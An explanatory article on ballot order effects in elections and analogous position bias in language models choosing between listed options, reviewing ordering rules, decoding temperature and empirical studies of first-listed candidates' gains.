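# Ballot order effects and option order bias in AI choices

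## What an order effect is, and how voters and language models meet a list

An order effect is a change in a choice caused only by the order of the options. Political scientists know it best from elections, where candidates often gain votes just from being listed first. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show the same effect when they choose from a list.

A voter who turned out for the governor's race finds five school board candidates further down the ballot: Lilian Cohen, Luis Garcia, Joe Li, Mary Tawa and Barbara Williams (names from a sample ballot). The voter has heard of none of them, and the ballot prints no party beside their names. Elsewhere, a customer asks an online shopping assistant that runs on a language model for wireless headphones under $100, and the assistant finds two pairs with the same battery life and average rating and almost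 the same price. The voter and the assistant each have to pick with very little information to distinguish the options.

If Cohen would win more votes at the top of that list than in the middle, with the same voters and rivals, the difference is a ballot order effect. This is an order effect in an election, and researchers measure it in votes or in the chance of winning. If the assistant recommends the first pair of headphones, but would have recommended the other pair had that one come first, it has a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or on the page. Primacy is an advantage for options near the start, and recency is an advantage for options near the end. The headphones are nearly the same, so the customer loses little either way, but the firm that makes the second pair loses the sale.

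He, Zheng and Han (2026) write in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* that a decision should stay the same as long as the task and the set of candidates do, a standard that position bias violates. They distinguish position bias from label bias, which is a preference for an identifier, such as the letter A, wherever it appears. In everyday prompts the option marked A also comes first, so telling the two biases apart takes some care.

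A list has to have some order, so the usual remedies either set the order by chance, which is called randomisation, or vary it. An election office can draw the five names once and print the result on every ballot, while a shopping service can shuffle the headphones for each query. Each candidate has a one-in-five chance of being drawn first, but whoever is drawn first then gets any advantage of the top line on every ballot.

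Rotation moves the names through the positions in a fixed cycle, so that each name holds each position about equally often. Cohen is listed first in the first district and last in the second, where Garcia is first, and so on. Counterbalancing means showing every option in every position equally often within one study or one decision. For the headphones, that takes two prompts, one in each order. For the candidates, five of the 120 possible orders are enough. However, a simple cycle doesn't balance which names appear next to each other, so Garcia still comes directly after Cohen in four of the five orders.

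### How a ballot gets its order

British ballot papers list individual candidates alphabetically by surname, then by first name where surnames match. Where people vote for party lists, the parties appear alphabetically by name (*Electoral Law Manner of Voting Research*, 2025). Alphabetical order is cheap and easy to check, but the ACE Project's *Importance in 'Mark Choice' Voting* points out that a party can exploit it by choosing its name or its candidates with the alphabet in mind.

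In the United States, each state sets its own rule for the order of candidates on the ballot. *Ballot Positions* (Norman-Eady, 2006), a survey for Connecticut's legislature, found that 14 states ordered candidates by earlier election results, nine by lottery and eight by surname. Others used party enrolment or let officials decide. Some of those laws will have changed since, but in October 2026 the MIT Election Lab still listed lotteries and party as the two most common methods.

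The school board voter would see a different list in each system. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 42* lists incumbents first on the ballot for regional school committees, then everyone else, with each group in alphabetical order. If Tawa holds the seat, the list runs Tawa, Cohen, Garcia, Li, Williams. It also bars political or other designations from that part of the ballot, so a voter who does not know the rule cannot tell from the ballot why Tawa is first.

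For every office, Florida's general election ballots list the candidates of the party that won the last race for governor first and the runner-up's candidates second, according to the Florida Senate's *Specifications for ballots* (2025). Its primary ballots are alphabetical. Arizona uses three methods. For contests for a party's nomination, state law, as reproduced in Justia's *Rotation of names on ballots* (2019), requires printers to rotate the names so that each candidate appears in each position about equally often. KJZZ's *Why Aren't Candidates' Names Just In Alphabetical Order On Arizona Ballots?* adds that some contests use a public draw, and that general election ballots put first the party whose candidate for governor led in that county, so the order can differ between neighbouring counties.

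Lotteries use different methods, which affect the odds. For the Australian House of Representatives, a blindfolded person draws numbered balls twice, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Positions on the ballot paper*. The first draw gives each candidate a number, and the second puts those numbers in order. Every voter in the constituency then sees the candidates in that same order.

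North Carolina draws a letter from a bingo machine, starts the alphabet there, and flips a coin to decide whether it runs forwards or backwards. The letter for the 2026 ballots was F, according to the local radio station WIZS. With an F, the school board list would start with Garcia if the alphabet ran forwards and Cohen if it ran backwards. The procedure is random, but it doesn't give every candidate the same chance of coming first. If the state used only the letter, Tawa would come first on eight letters (M to T) and Williams on three (U, V and W). The coin flip narrows that gap to 11 chances in 52 for Tawa and nine for Williams, but it gives Li 13.

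The California Secretary of State avoids this by randomly drawing all 26 letters to make a new alphabet, which gives candidates with different initials equal chances. The new alphabet applies to every letter of a name, so the order of Campbell and Carlson depends on whether M or R was drawn first. The five names here come from the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials. In its example, the drawn alphabet begins A, Z, R, C, H, E, W, L, and the school board list becomes Cohen, Williams, Li, Garcia, Tawa.

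California then rotates the names for statewide offices through its 80 Assembly districts. With five candidates, each would be listed first in 16 districts, an equal share of districts but only roughly an equal share of voters. Names for state legislative offices stay in the order of the drawn alphabet, without rotation.

### How a prompt gets its order

The order of options in a prompt, the text that goes into a language model, is mostly a by-product of how the options got there. A customer who asks which of two headphones is better will type the names in whatever order they come to mind. If the assistant searches the web, the search engine's ranking may carry over. A product database may return its records by stock number or date of entry. The platform can also set the order deliberately, by sorting on price or on its own estimate of what the customer wants.

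ChatGPT's shopping features draw on several of these sources. OpenAI says one of them, shopping research, reads product pages on retail sites directly. OpenAI also receives product data through Shopify's catalogue and from large retailers such as Target and Best Buy. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the system considers this material along with the customer's request, any stored preferences and answers the model generated before looking at new search results. It then ranks each product's merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item. The price shown at first is typically the first merchant's, which may not be the lowest.

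The list of product descriptions that the model reads is easy to confuse with the list of results that the customer sees. The order of the results can affect the customer's choice too, but a position bias in the model concerns the list that the model reads, which the customer will seldom see.

Order can also carry information. The top search result may well be the better match, and the top name on a Massachusetts ballot may belong to someone with experience in the job, so a voter or a model can reasonably give the first option some credit. But this means a count of how often the first option wins combines the merits that put it first with the effect of being first. Only the second is an order effect, and isolating it requires an order unrelated to merit.

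### How a language model produces a choice

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate these probabilities with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

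A choice between products works the same way. The prompt contains the customer's request, descriptions of two pairs of headphones labeled A and B, and perhaps an instruction to answer with a letter. The model's "choice" is whichever letter the program picks from the probabilities for the next word. Because the prompt is a single run of text, one description has to come before the other.

The probabilities start out as scores. If $u_i$ is the score of word $i$, its probability is

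$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the pick. In Jurafsky and Martin's example a temperature of 1 leaves "all" at 0.44. Lowering it to 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10 the four words are almost level. As the temperature approaches zero, the program simply takes the most probable word every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

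According to the formula, lowering the temperature can make an order effect stronger. Suppose the two pairs of headphones are equally good, but whichever is listed first gets a score 0.3 higher because of its position. At a temperature of 1, the first pair wins about 57% of the time. At 0.5 it wins 65% of the time, at 0.1 it wins 95%, and under greedy decoding it always wins.

Users of recent models often cannot change the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects any temperature except the default of 1, and LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different models, documents a similar restriction for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice in practice, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. If a model changes its pick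 after someone reverses the list, the change may therefore be due to chance, so a single reversal is weak evidence of an order effect.

Recent models also tend to write before they choose. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that in this model "thinking is always on". The model can reason in writing about battery life and comfort before it names a product, and each word it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. The choice then depends on word probabilities throughout the passage. This gives the model a chance to compare the options properly, but it also means the order of the list can influence the choice at more points.

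Language models often appear in research on order effects as judges or agents. A judge model scores or compares outputs, usually those of other models, so it might compare two draft answers instead of the two headphones. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying the headphones or calling a software tool to check whether they are in stock.

### Many voters and one model

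An election adds up the choices of many people, who differ in what they know and how much they care, and who usually see only one ballot each. Suppose that three in every hundred voters choose the top name whoever it is, and the rest vote on what they know. The top candidate gains up to three percentage points, but no single ballot shows whether the order affected that vote, so researchers have to compare groups of voters who saw different orders. Rotating the names across ballots spreads those three votes among the candidates without changing how the three voters choose.

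A language model brings the same order bias to every query. Suppose the hypothetical bonus of 0.3 holds and a database always lists the same pair of headphones first. If a million customers ask about two evenly matched pairs, the model will recommend the first pair about 574,000 times and the other about 426,000 times. Under greedy decoding, it will recommend the first pair every time. There are no better-informed choosers to reduce the effect. This example assumes a single model, but companies run several at once, give them different instructions and replace them every few months, and a bias in one version may shrink or change direction in the next.

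A model can answer the same question again. In a new session, it has no record of its first answer unless someone puts it into the prompt, so a researcher or a shopping service can run a swap test, which reverses the list and compares the two answers. If the model picks the same headphones both times, the order probably made no difference. If it picks whatever came first both times, position is the likely reason. Voters can't be tested this way because they would remember the first ballot, and the law allows only one. An election can balance the order across voters, whereas an AI service can balance it within a single decision, before anyone buys anything, though this requires running the model twice.

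Outsiders can also learn more about the order of names on a ballot than about the order of options in a prompt. Ballots are public, and election offices publish the draws that set the order of names, so a political scientist can work out decades later which candidate was listed first in each place. Prompts mostly stay inside the company that runs the AI service.

An election also has no correct answer. If order moves votes from Garcia to Cohen, one can call that unfair without having a view on who would run the schools better. Some AI choices, such as the one between the matched headphones, have no correct answer either. But when a judge model picks a faulty proof over a correct one because the faulty one came first, the order effect also makes the model's answer wrong.

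## How much ballot position changes votes and winners

The candidate listed first on the ballot usually gains an average of one to three percentage points in party primaries and in local races without party labels, though some estimates for less prominent offices reach ten points. Political scientists agree much less about the effect on well-known candidates with a party label beside their names. One group of researchers has found gains even for presidential candidates, while another has found no gain distinguishable from zero. In California's local elections, the extra votes change the winner in about one race in twenty.

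### Why alphabetical ballots cannot show the effect

Most of the 24 earlier studies reviewed in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) compared how candidates in different ballot positions did across many elections, usually with alphabetical ballots. Candidates near the top tended to do better. But they also had surnames from early in the alphabet, and voters may favour such names wherever they appear on the ballot.

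Miller and Krosnick give some reasons why surnames might affect votes regardless of ballot position. People tend to like their own initials and other people who share them. More people have surnames from the first half of the alphabet than from the second. In the 1996–97 telephone book for Columbus, Ohio, the first half filled 655 pages and the second half 374. Common names are also more familiar, and people tend to like what is familiar. Surnames can also be associated with ethnic background, and so with support from a particular community. If Cohen beats Williams on an alphabetical ballot, we can't tell whether the name or the top position made the difference. Adding more alphabetical elections doesn't help, because name and position are linked in all of them.

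Random ordering breaks this link because it makes strong and weak candidates equally likely to be listed first, whatever their surnames. Researchers can then compare areas that used different orders in the same race, or count how often the first candidate wins across thousands of races with one order each.

Rotating names without a random draw can come close to random assignment. In Ohio in 1992, officials started from alphabetical order and rotated the names through the precincts, the small areas where Americans vote. Miller and Krosnick checked whether precincts with different orders also differed in registration or turnout. Only two of 159 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about eight.

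### California's lottery as an experiment

Under California's election code, each letter in the alphabet draw goes on a slip of paper inside an opaque capsule, and all the capsules have the same weight, size and texture. Officials shake the container, take the capsules out one at a time and read the letters aloud. The draw happens after candidates have entered, so they can't choose a race based on the order of the letters.

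Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. They first tested 23 of the drawn alphabets and found no sign that officials had drawn them unfairly. They then estimated the effect of being listed first by taking each candidate's average vote share in the districts where that candidate was listed first and subtracting the average share in all other districts.

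However, the state draws only one alphabet per election. That alphabet sets the order in the first of the 80 Assembly districts, and the rotation fixes the order in the other 79. The presidential ballot in 2000 had seven candidates, so George W. Bush came first in every seventh district, or 11 or 12 in all. The draw decided only which of the seven possible sets of districts he got.

This matters for the confidence interval, the range of values that researchers regard as compatible with their data. The usual formulas are right if each district has its own draw, because a candidate's lucky and unlucky districts then tend to cancel out. With a single draw they may not cancel out, because district numbers run roughly from north to south and are therefore related to the political map. One set of every seventh district can happen to be more Republican than the next. Ho and Imai found that intervals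 calculated as if the 80 districts were independent are too narrow, which makes chance differences look like effects of ballot position.

Testing each candidate separately adds to the problem. Suppose order has no effect at all and a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce less than 10% of the time. With seven independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

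Statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large, because an estimate is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated it. A researcher who highlights the largest significant result will therefore overstate the effect. Ho and Imai used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

### Do major-party candidates gain anything?

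Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties. They found a significant order effect in 57 of them, averaging about 2.5 percentage points and nearly always favouring the first name. They found little evidence of an effect for famous candidates. Neither George H. W. Bush nor Bill Clinton gained significantly from first place in any county. In the race for the US Senate, both major-party candidates gained significantly in Franklin County, by 3.4 and 2.3 points, but not in the other two counties. Miller and Krosnick concluded that order effects had probably done little damage to American democracy.

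In 2003, Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported a much larger effect in California's 2000 presidential election, where Bush won 9.5 percentage points more when listed first than when listed last. The MIT Election Lab contrasts this with an effect of just under two points on other states' ballots. Krosnick suggested an explanation in Ohio State News' *New research shows candidate name order will matter in California recall election*: even well-informed voters may be torn between the candidates, and some of them settle on the first name.

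Ho and Imai reanalysed the Bush result and attributed it to Bush being listed first in more heavily Republican districts. The share of voters registered as Republicans, which the state records before the election and ballot order cannot affect, varied across Bush's seven positions in almost the same way as his vote did. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, instead of only with last place, the gain fell to about one point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For Al Gore, comparing first with last gives a loss of 4.5 points, which makes little sense as an effect of being listed first but is easy to explain by chance differences between districts.

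To get beyond a single lucky or unlucky draw, Ho and Imai pooled 473 candidates in 80 statewide races. Their average gains from first place, in percentage points of the vote, were as follows, with standard errors in brackets. (A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.)

| Type of election | Democratic | Republican | Green | Libertarian | Nonpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
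| General elections | 0.05 (0.46) | −0.06 (0.53) | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.23 (0.02) | 1.95 (0.30) |
| Primaries | 1.89 (0.32) | 2.16 (0.46) | 3.15 (1.16) | 6.59 (1.42) | 3.44 (0.78) |

Major-party candidates showed no detectable gain in general elections but gained about two points in primaries. Minor-party candidates gained in both. Even a few tenths of a point is a lot for a party that wins one or two per cent of the vote.

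Ho and Imai put the gain for nonpartisan candidates at three points in their abstract and two in their introduction. Their detailed results show gains of 1.95 points in general elections and 3.44 in primaries. The general election figure seems to combine two quite different groups. Candidates for superintendent of education, the only nonpartisan office in the data, gained 4.0 points in general elections. Independents who ran for partisan offices gained almost nothing and appear to pull the average down.

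The figures for the major parties are less conclusive than they look. With a standard error of 0.46, the 95% interval for Democrats runs from about −0.9 to +0.9, so Ho and Imai could easily have missed a gain of half a point. Democrats' vote shares differ enormously between San Francisco and rural districts, which makes a small order effect hard to detect. Libertarians' shares are low everywhere, so a gain of 0.2 points is easier to detect. Some of the apparent difference between major and minor parties therefore comes from how precisely the effects can be measured.

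*Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* (Pasek and colleagues, 2014) re-examined California elections, using data on 402 candidates in 76 statewide general elections. It found a small advantage for the first name with every statistical method it used. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 93% of those California candidates did better when listed first. It also says that Ho and Imai did not adjust for party registration in each district, and that their data contained a substantial number of entry errors, which Pasek and colleagues corrected.

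Adjusting for registration seems sound. It removes the kind of accident that produced the Bush figure and should make estimates for major-party candidates more precise. But the 93% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes minor-party candidates, whose gains nobody disputes, and measures how many candidates gained rather than how much.

New Hampshire is in some ways a hard place to find ballot order effects. Its voters are unusually engaged in politics, and its general election ballots list each party's candidates in a column, which makes the party label difficult to miss. The state rotates those columns across 323 towns, city wards and other voting places. MacInnis and colleagues ran 84 tests on elections held there between 2000 and 2016. Candidates got more votes when listed first in 90% of the 51 tests from primaries and 67% of the 33 from general elections. That comes to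 about 81% overall, although their abstract gives 86%.

In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump gained 1.7 percentage points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5. Neither result is strong by itself, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as Trump's about 5% of the time and one as large as Clinton's about 7%. The combined estimate for the two candidates is 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 3% of the time. The voting places with different column orders had similar party registration and had voted similarly in the previous presidential election, so this result doesn't have the problem that the Bush result had. Krosnick and Miller, two of the study's co-authors, disclosed payments from two New Hampshire campaign committees, one of which belonged to another co-author.

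The 9.5-point gain for Bush almost certainly arose because the places that listed him first happened to favor him already. A small gain for major-party candidates is plausible, and an effect of slightly under one point is within the margins of error of both the New Hampshire result and Ho and Imai's. An effect of that size could decide only a very close election, and only if every voter saw the same order.

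### Primaries and ballots without party labels

The evidence is much more consistent for primaries, where party labels can't help voters choose between candidates of the same party. In the 1998 and 2000 primaries, Ho and Imai found significant gains from being listed first for 72 of 128 candidates, after correcting for the number of tests. Some of these gains were large. In the 1998 Republican primary for lieutenant governor, for example, being listed first gave the runner-up, Richard Mountjoy, about nine points in a race he lost by ten.

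*The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, which rotates the order of names from precinct to precinct. The city has more than 5,600 precincts, averaging about 80 voters each, so every neighbourhood contains a mixture of orders. Koppell and Steen added up the votes for each position, regardless of whose name was in it. The primary for governor had four candidates, so each position should have received 25% of the vote if order made no difference. The first position received 27.3%.

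Candidates listed first had an advantage in 71 of the city's 79 contests. For local offices, the median advantage was 3.6 points, about twice as large as in the best-known races, although the individual estimates are noisy. Koppell and Steen objected that Miller and Krosnick's reassuring conclusion rested only on general elections, since where one party dominates, its primary may be the only competitive election.

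The effects were even larger in Texas. As MacInnis and colleagues report, Grant found that every candidate in the state's 2014 Democratic and Republican primaries did better when listed first, by an average of 5.3 percentage points and by as much as 10.5.

The effect was much smaller in Portugal, where people vote for party lists and a draw sets the order of the parties in each constituency. Riera and Azores analysed the country's parliamentary elections from 1979 to 2022 in *Does Ballot Order Influence Election Outcomes?* and found that parties at the top did only marginally better. This fits the American pattern, since Portuguese voters always have a party name to guide them.

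### From extra votes to changed winners

A gain in votes changes the result only if the race is close enough, so researchers have often compared the advantage of being listed first with the winner's margin. In seven of the 79 New York contests, the advantage was larger than the margin. Order may not have decided all seven, because the winner may not have benefited from it. In an Australian study by King and Leigh, the estimated advantage exceeded the margin in 40 of 595 races, but the winner had been listed first in only five of those 40.

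In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) avoided the problem by counting winners instead of votes. They used data from 7,846 California elections for city councils, school boards and community college boards between 1995 and 2008. These races list candidates by the state's randomly drawn alphabet but do not rotate the order, so all voters in a race see the same list. The researchers therefore could not compare areas within a race, but over thousands of races the random draw should put equally good candidates in every position.

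Their estimate for position $p$ is

$$\hat\theta_p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(Y_{p,j} - \frac{K_j}{N_j}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of races, and $Y_{p,j}$ is 1 if the candidate in position $p$ won a seat in race $j$ and 0 if not. Race $j$ has $K_j$ seats and $N_j$ candidates. With two seats and five candidates, each candidate has a 0.4 chance of winning if order makes no difference. A win then counts as +0.6 and a loss as −0.4, so the average over many races should be close to zero.

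Meredith and Salant's data include 523 races of exactly this kind. Each position should have produced about 0.4 × 523 = 209.2 winners.

| Ballot position | Expected winners | Actual winners | Share of races won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 209.2 | 247 | 47.2% |
| Second | 209.2 | 213 | 40.7% |
| Third | 209.2 | 200 | 38.2% |
| Fourth | 209.2 | 174 | 33.3% |
| Fifth | 209.2 | 212 | 40.5% |

The first position had about 38 more winners than expected. Chance typically shifts such a count by about 11, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the school board race with Cohen at the top had two seats, an average candidate in Cohen's position would win about 47 times in 100 instead of 40. Candidates listed fourth did worst, and those listed last did slightly better than expected. Across all the races in the data, the gain at the top also came mainly at the expense of candidates listed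 in the middle.

Over the full set of 7,846 races, first-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time. Without an order effect they would have won 50.3%. (The expected figure is this high because many of the races filled two or three seats.) Meredith and Salant describe the difference as about one in ten of the elections that the first candidate would otherwise lose:

$$\frac{55.1 - 50.3}{100 - 50.3} \approx 0.10$$

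The one-in-ten figure covers only elections that the first candidate would otherwise lose. In 100 typical races, that candidate would lose about 50 without the advantage of being listed first. Being listed first turns about five of those losses into wins, which is about one in 21 of all races.

Being listed first can raise a candidate's chance of winning by more than it raises their vote share, because some races are very close. In contests with two candidates and one seat, being listed first added about 1.3 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. The opponent lost the same amount, so the gap between them moved by about 2.5 points. This raised the first-listed candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 53.1%.

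Meredith and Salant also followed the winners to their next election. Those who had won from the top of the ballot were more likely to lose than those who had won from other positions. One possible reason is that being listed first had helped some weaker candidates win.

### Who gains most

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) extended the Californian data to 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021. First-listed candidates received 33% of the vote on average, and later candidates 22.9%. Most of that gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per race, not from ballot order, because crowded races supply most of the later positions and split the vote more ways. For example, if one race had two equally popular candidates and another had five, and order had no effect, the two first-listed candidates would still average 35% of the vote and the five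 others 26%.

After accounting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimate that being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The estimate for winning agrees well with Meredith and Salant's, but the two datasets overlap heavily, so this is more an extension of their work than an independent check.

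They mainly wanted to know whether some candidates gain more than others. Among candidates who did not already hold the office, first place added 1.9 percentage points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates. Women gained slightly more than men, but the difference was not significant. The differences look larger for the chance of winning, which first place raised by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and just under 2.5 points for white men.

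Freeder and colleagues think that first place draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook. The lottery assigns only ballot positions, so it gives good evidence that the gains differ between candidates but can't show why. The researchers also inferred each candidate's ethnicity from first name, surname and county, which will sometimes be wrong. The gap between white and non-white candidates' gains was widest in the most Republican counties, where first place added about three points for non-white candidates and one point for white candidates. It was also wide in counties with many Hispanic residents. These patterns suggest different explanations. For example, first place might help non-white candidates overcome a stereotype in the Republican counties and attract voters from their own community in the heavily Hispanic ones.

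Ballot order can also affect policy after the election. Freeder and colleagues describe a study of Californian school boards by Shi and Singleton, who made use of the ballot-order lottery sometimes listing an educator first. Where those educators won seats, school districts raised teachers' salaries and opened fewer charter schools.

### When the effect is larger

Order matters more when the ballot gives voters less information. Miller and Krosnick found stronger effects in Ohio when the ballot showed no party labels, and the primaries in California and New Hampshire fit the same pattern. But offices without party labels also tend to be obscure, so it is hard to tell whether the missing labels or the lack of publicity makes the effect stronger. Ho and Imai could not separate the two because they had only one nonpartisan office to study.

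All the local offices in Freeder and colleagues' data are nonpartisan. Candidates gained the most from being listed first in races for less visible offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member. In races for mayor, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Publicity therefore seems to matter even when no race has party labels.

MacInnis and colleagues measured publicity in New Hampshire by counting newspaper articles about the candidates in the six months before each election. The effect of ballot position was 2.4 points smaller in the most publicised contests than in the least publicised. When they also accounted for party labels, incumbents and the closeness of the race, the difference was still sizeable but no longer statistically significant. In Ohio, Miller and Krosnick found a stronger effect in counties where voters knew less about politics.

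High turnout may also increase the effect, because presidential races bring in voters who know little about local contests. Pasek and colleagues found larger effects in years with higher turnout. Freeder and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.5 points in local races held alongside presidential elections and 1.1 points in those held separately, but the difference could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference between local races held with statewide general elections and other local races.

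The effect of ballot order may also depend on the voting method. MacInnis and colleagues report that in Ohio's 2004 presidential race, being listed first gained both Bush and John Kerry about four points among voters who used touch screens, more than among those who used paper ballots or punch cards. One possible reason is that touch screens prompt people to vote in every race, including those they would otherwise skip.

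Evidence is mixed on whether having an incumbent on the ballot weakens the effect. It did in Ohio and New Hampshire, but in California's local races Meredith and Salant found much the same effect whether or not an incumbent had left a seat open. Being listed first raised incumbents' chance of winning by about two percentage points more than it raised other candidates'.

A longer list should also help the first candidate, since reading every name takes more effort. Ho and Imai found that the effect grew roughly with the number of candidates. In Meredith and Salant's data, being listed first added 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in races with three or four candidates and 3.4 points in races with five to nine. But Freeder and colleagues found fairly similar effects in races of all sizes.

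Part of this disagreement may come from how the studies define vote share. Meredith and Salant multiply each candidate's share by the number of seats, which makes gains look larger in races with several seats, and almost all of their crowded races had two or three seats. As they point out, crowded races may also differ from small ones in other ways. The lottery randomizes only the order of the names, so it doesn't rule out those differences.

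## Why voters favour the first name

Researchers have five main explanations for the first name's advantage. Voters may stop reading once they find someone acceptable, think of more reasons to support the early names, remember some parts of the list better, or treat the order as a clue about the candidates. Campaigns may also work harder when their candidate is drawn first. Any of these could help the first candidate, so the most useful evidence comes from elections where the explanations predict different results.

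### Stopping at the first acceptable name

The most common explanation is satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing voter reads down the ballot and votes for the first candidate who meets a minimum standard. Suppose each of the five school board candidates has a one-in-five chance of meeting a voter's standard, and the voter picks the best of the five if none does. The first name then gets that vote about 27% of the time, the second 23%, the third 19%, the fourth 17% and the fifth 15%, even though the candidates are equally good on average.

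Ho and Imai offer a reason for stopping. Considering a candidate takes effort, so a voter weighs that effort against the chance that the next name will be better. After reading name $k$, the voter stops if

$$\pi B_{k+1} < c_{k+1}$$

Here $B_{k+1}$ is the benefit the voter expects from considering the next candidate, $\pi$ is the probability that one vote decides the election, and $c_{k+1}$ is the effort. (Ho and Imai state the rule in words, with the inequality the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

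A voter who follows this rule considers Cohen, at the top, before Williams, at the bottom, and can choose Cohen without ever considering Williams. Each name therefore gets at least as many readers as the name below it, which gives early candidates an advantage and rules out any advantage for the middle or the end. The rule does not account for voters who treat the order as a clue.

If voters followed the rule literally, almost no one would read even the first name, because a single vote so rarely decides an election. The rule is more useful for comparing races. It implies that voters will tend to read less when the list is long, the names are unfamiliar or the office seems unimportant.

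Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, checked this with about 23,000 local races in California, many of which also appear in the earlier Californian studies. Being listed first added 0.9 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in county races, 1.2 points in city races and 2.0 points in races for special districts, which are small local bodies such as water boards. Firoozi and Carney also used Google searches to measure public interest in each type of office. The estimated gain ranged from 2.3 points for the least-searched offices to roughly zero for the most-searched.

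Firoozi and Carney found that the last name also gained about 0.6 points in races with five or more candidates, after allowing for a gradual decline down the list. They attribute this to the greater effort of reading a long list. But a voter who gives up early never reaches the last name, so at least some voters must be reading in another way, perhaps by glancing at both ends.

Satisficing better predicts who gains from being listed first. The more voters would accept a candidate, the more that candidate should gain from being read early. California prints candidates' occupations on the ballot, and Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first was worth about 2.9 points to incumbents and 0.9 to everyone else. In races for school board and superintendent, it was worth 3.0 points to educators and 1.7 to other candidates. Meredith and Salant found a similar pattern in races with five to nine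 candidates, where being listed first added 2.5 points for candidates at the 10th percentile of vote share and 4.4 for those at the 90th. In races with three or four candidates, a candidate's strength made little difference to the gain.

These differences make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from people who mark the top box without reading, since such people would help every first-listed candidate equally. But the differences don't show that satisficing is the cause, because a voter who reads the entire list but thinks hardest about the first name would also help a first-listed candidate more when that candidate has good qualifications.

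### A test in races with several seats

In California's local races with two or three seats, each voter has as many votes as there are seats. Meredith and Salant realised that satisficing makes unusual predictions about these races.

Suppose the school board has two open seats and the ballot lists Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams, in that order. A satisficing voter considers Cohen first and may use one vote. At least one vote is left for Garcia, who gets the same consideration as Cohen. Li is the first candidate who can lose out, because a voter who accepted both Cohen and Garcia has no votes left. With three seats, Tawa would be the first at risk.

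Satisficing predicts that candidates listed first and second will win equally often, because the lottery makes them equally good on average. It also predicts a drop in wins after position $K$ when there are $K$ seats. Meredith and Salant's counts of winners, for races with at least two losing candidates, look quite different from these predictions.

| Seats | Races | Winners from first place | Second | Third | Fourth |
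|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,857 | 865 | 770 | 768 | 710 |
| Three | 1,545 | 914 | 775 | 727 | 701 |

In both rows, the largest drop is between first and second place. Second and third place did almost equally well in the two-seat races, where second should have done clearly better. Overall, first-placed candidates won 52.3% of the time and second-placed candidates 45.4%, a gap of 6.9 points with a standard error of 1.3.

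Meredith and Salant also compared second place's lead over third in the two kinds of race. Satisficing predicts a larger lead when there are only two seats. The lead was instead 2.7 points smaller, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The test assumes that voters know they have several votes. Someone who thinks they have only one may use it on Cohen and never consider Garcia. To check this assumption, Meredith and Salant looked at 1,313 ballots from a 2006 school board race in Fullerton that allowed three votes. Among people who voted in that race, 66% used all three votes and about 25% used only one. Some of the single votes may have been deliberate. Nearly half went to the only candidate who wasn't an incumbent, whose supporters had a good reason not to help the others. But the ballots came from four precincts that weren't chosen at random.

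Meredith and Salant therefore also worked out what would happen if every voter cast a single vote. Let $F$ be the chance that a candidate falls short of a voter's standard. The first candidate gets the vote with probability $1-F$, the second with probability $F(1-F)$ and the third with probability $F^2(1-F)$. Each also gets an equal share of the votes from people who find nobody acceptable, which cancels out when one position is subtracted from another:

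$$P_1-P_2=(1-F)^2 \qquad\qquad P_2-P_3=F(1-F)^2$$

Setting the first gap to the observed 6.9 points gives an $F$ of about 0.74, so the second gap should be about 5.1 points, but it was only 1.4.

This last calculation is less decisive than the main test because it treats gaps in wins as gaps in votes and assumes that every voter uses the same rule and standard. If instead only one voter in nine behaves this way, and these voters find four names in five acceptable, the formulas reproduce both gaps. Voters with such a low standard come close to choosing the first name unless they know something against it, and the Fullerton ballots are consistent with a minority of voters doing so. The multi-seat races do rule out ordinary satisficing by people who use all their votes as the explanation for most of the effect.

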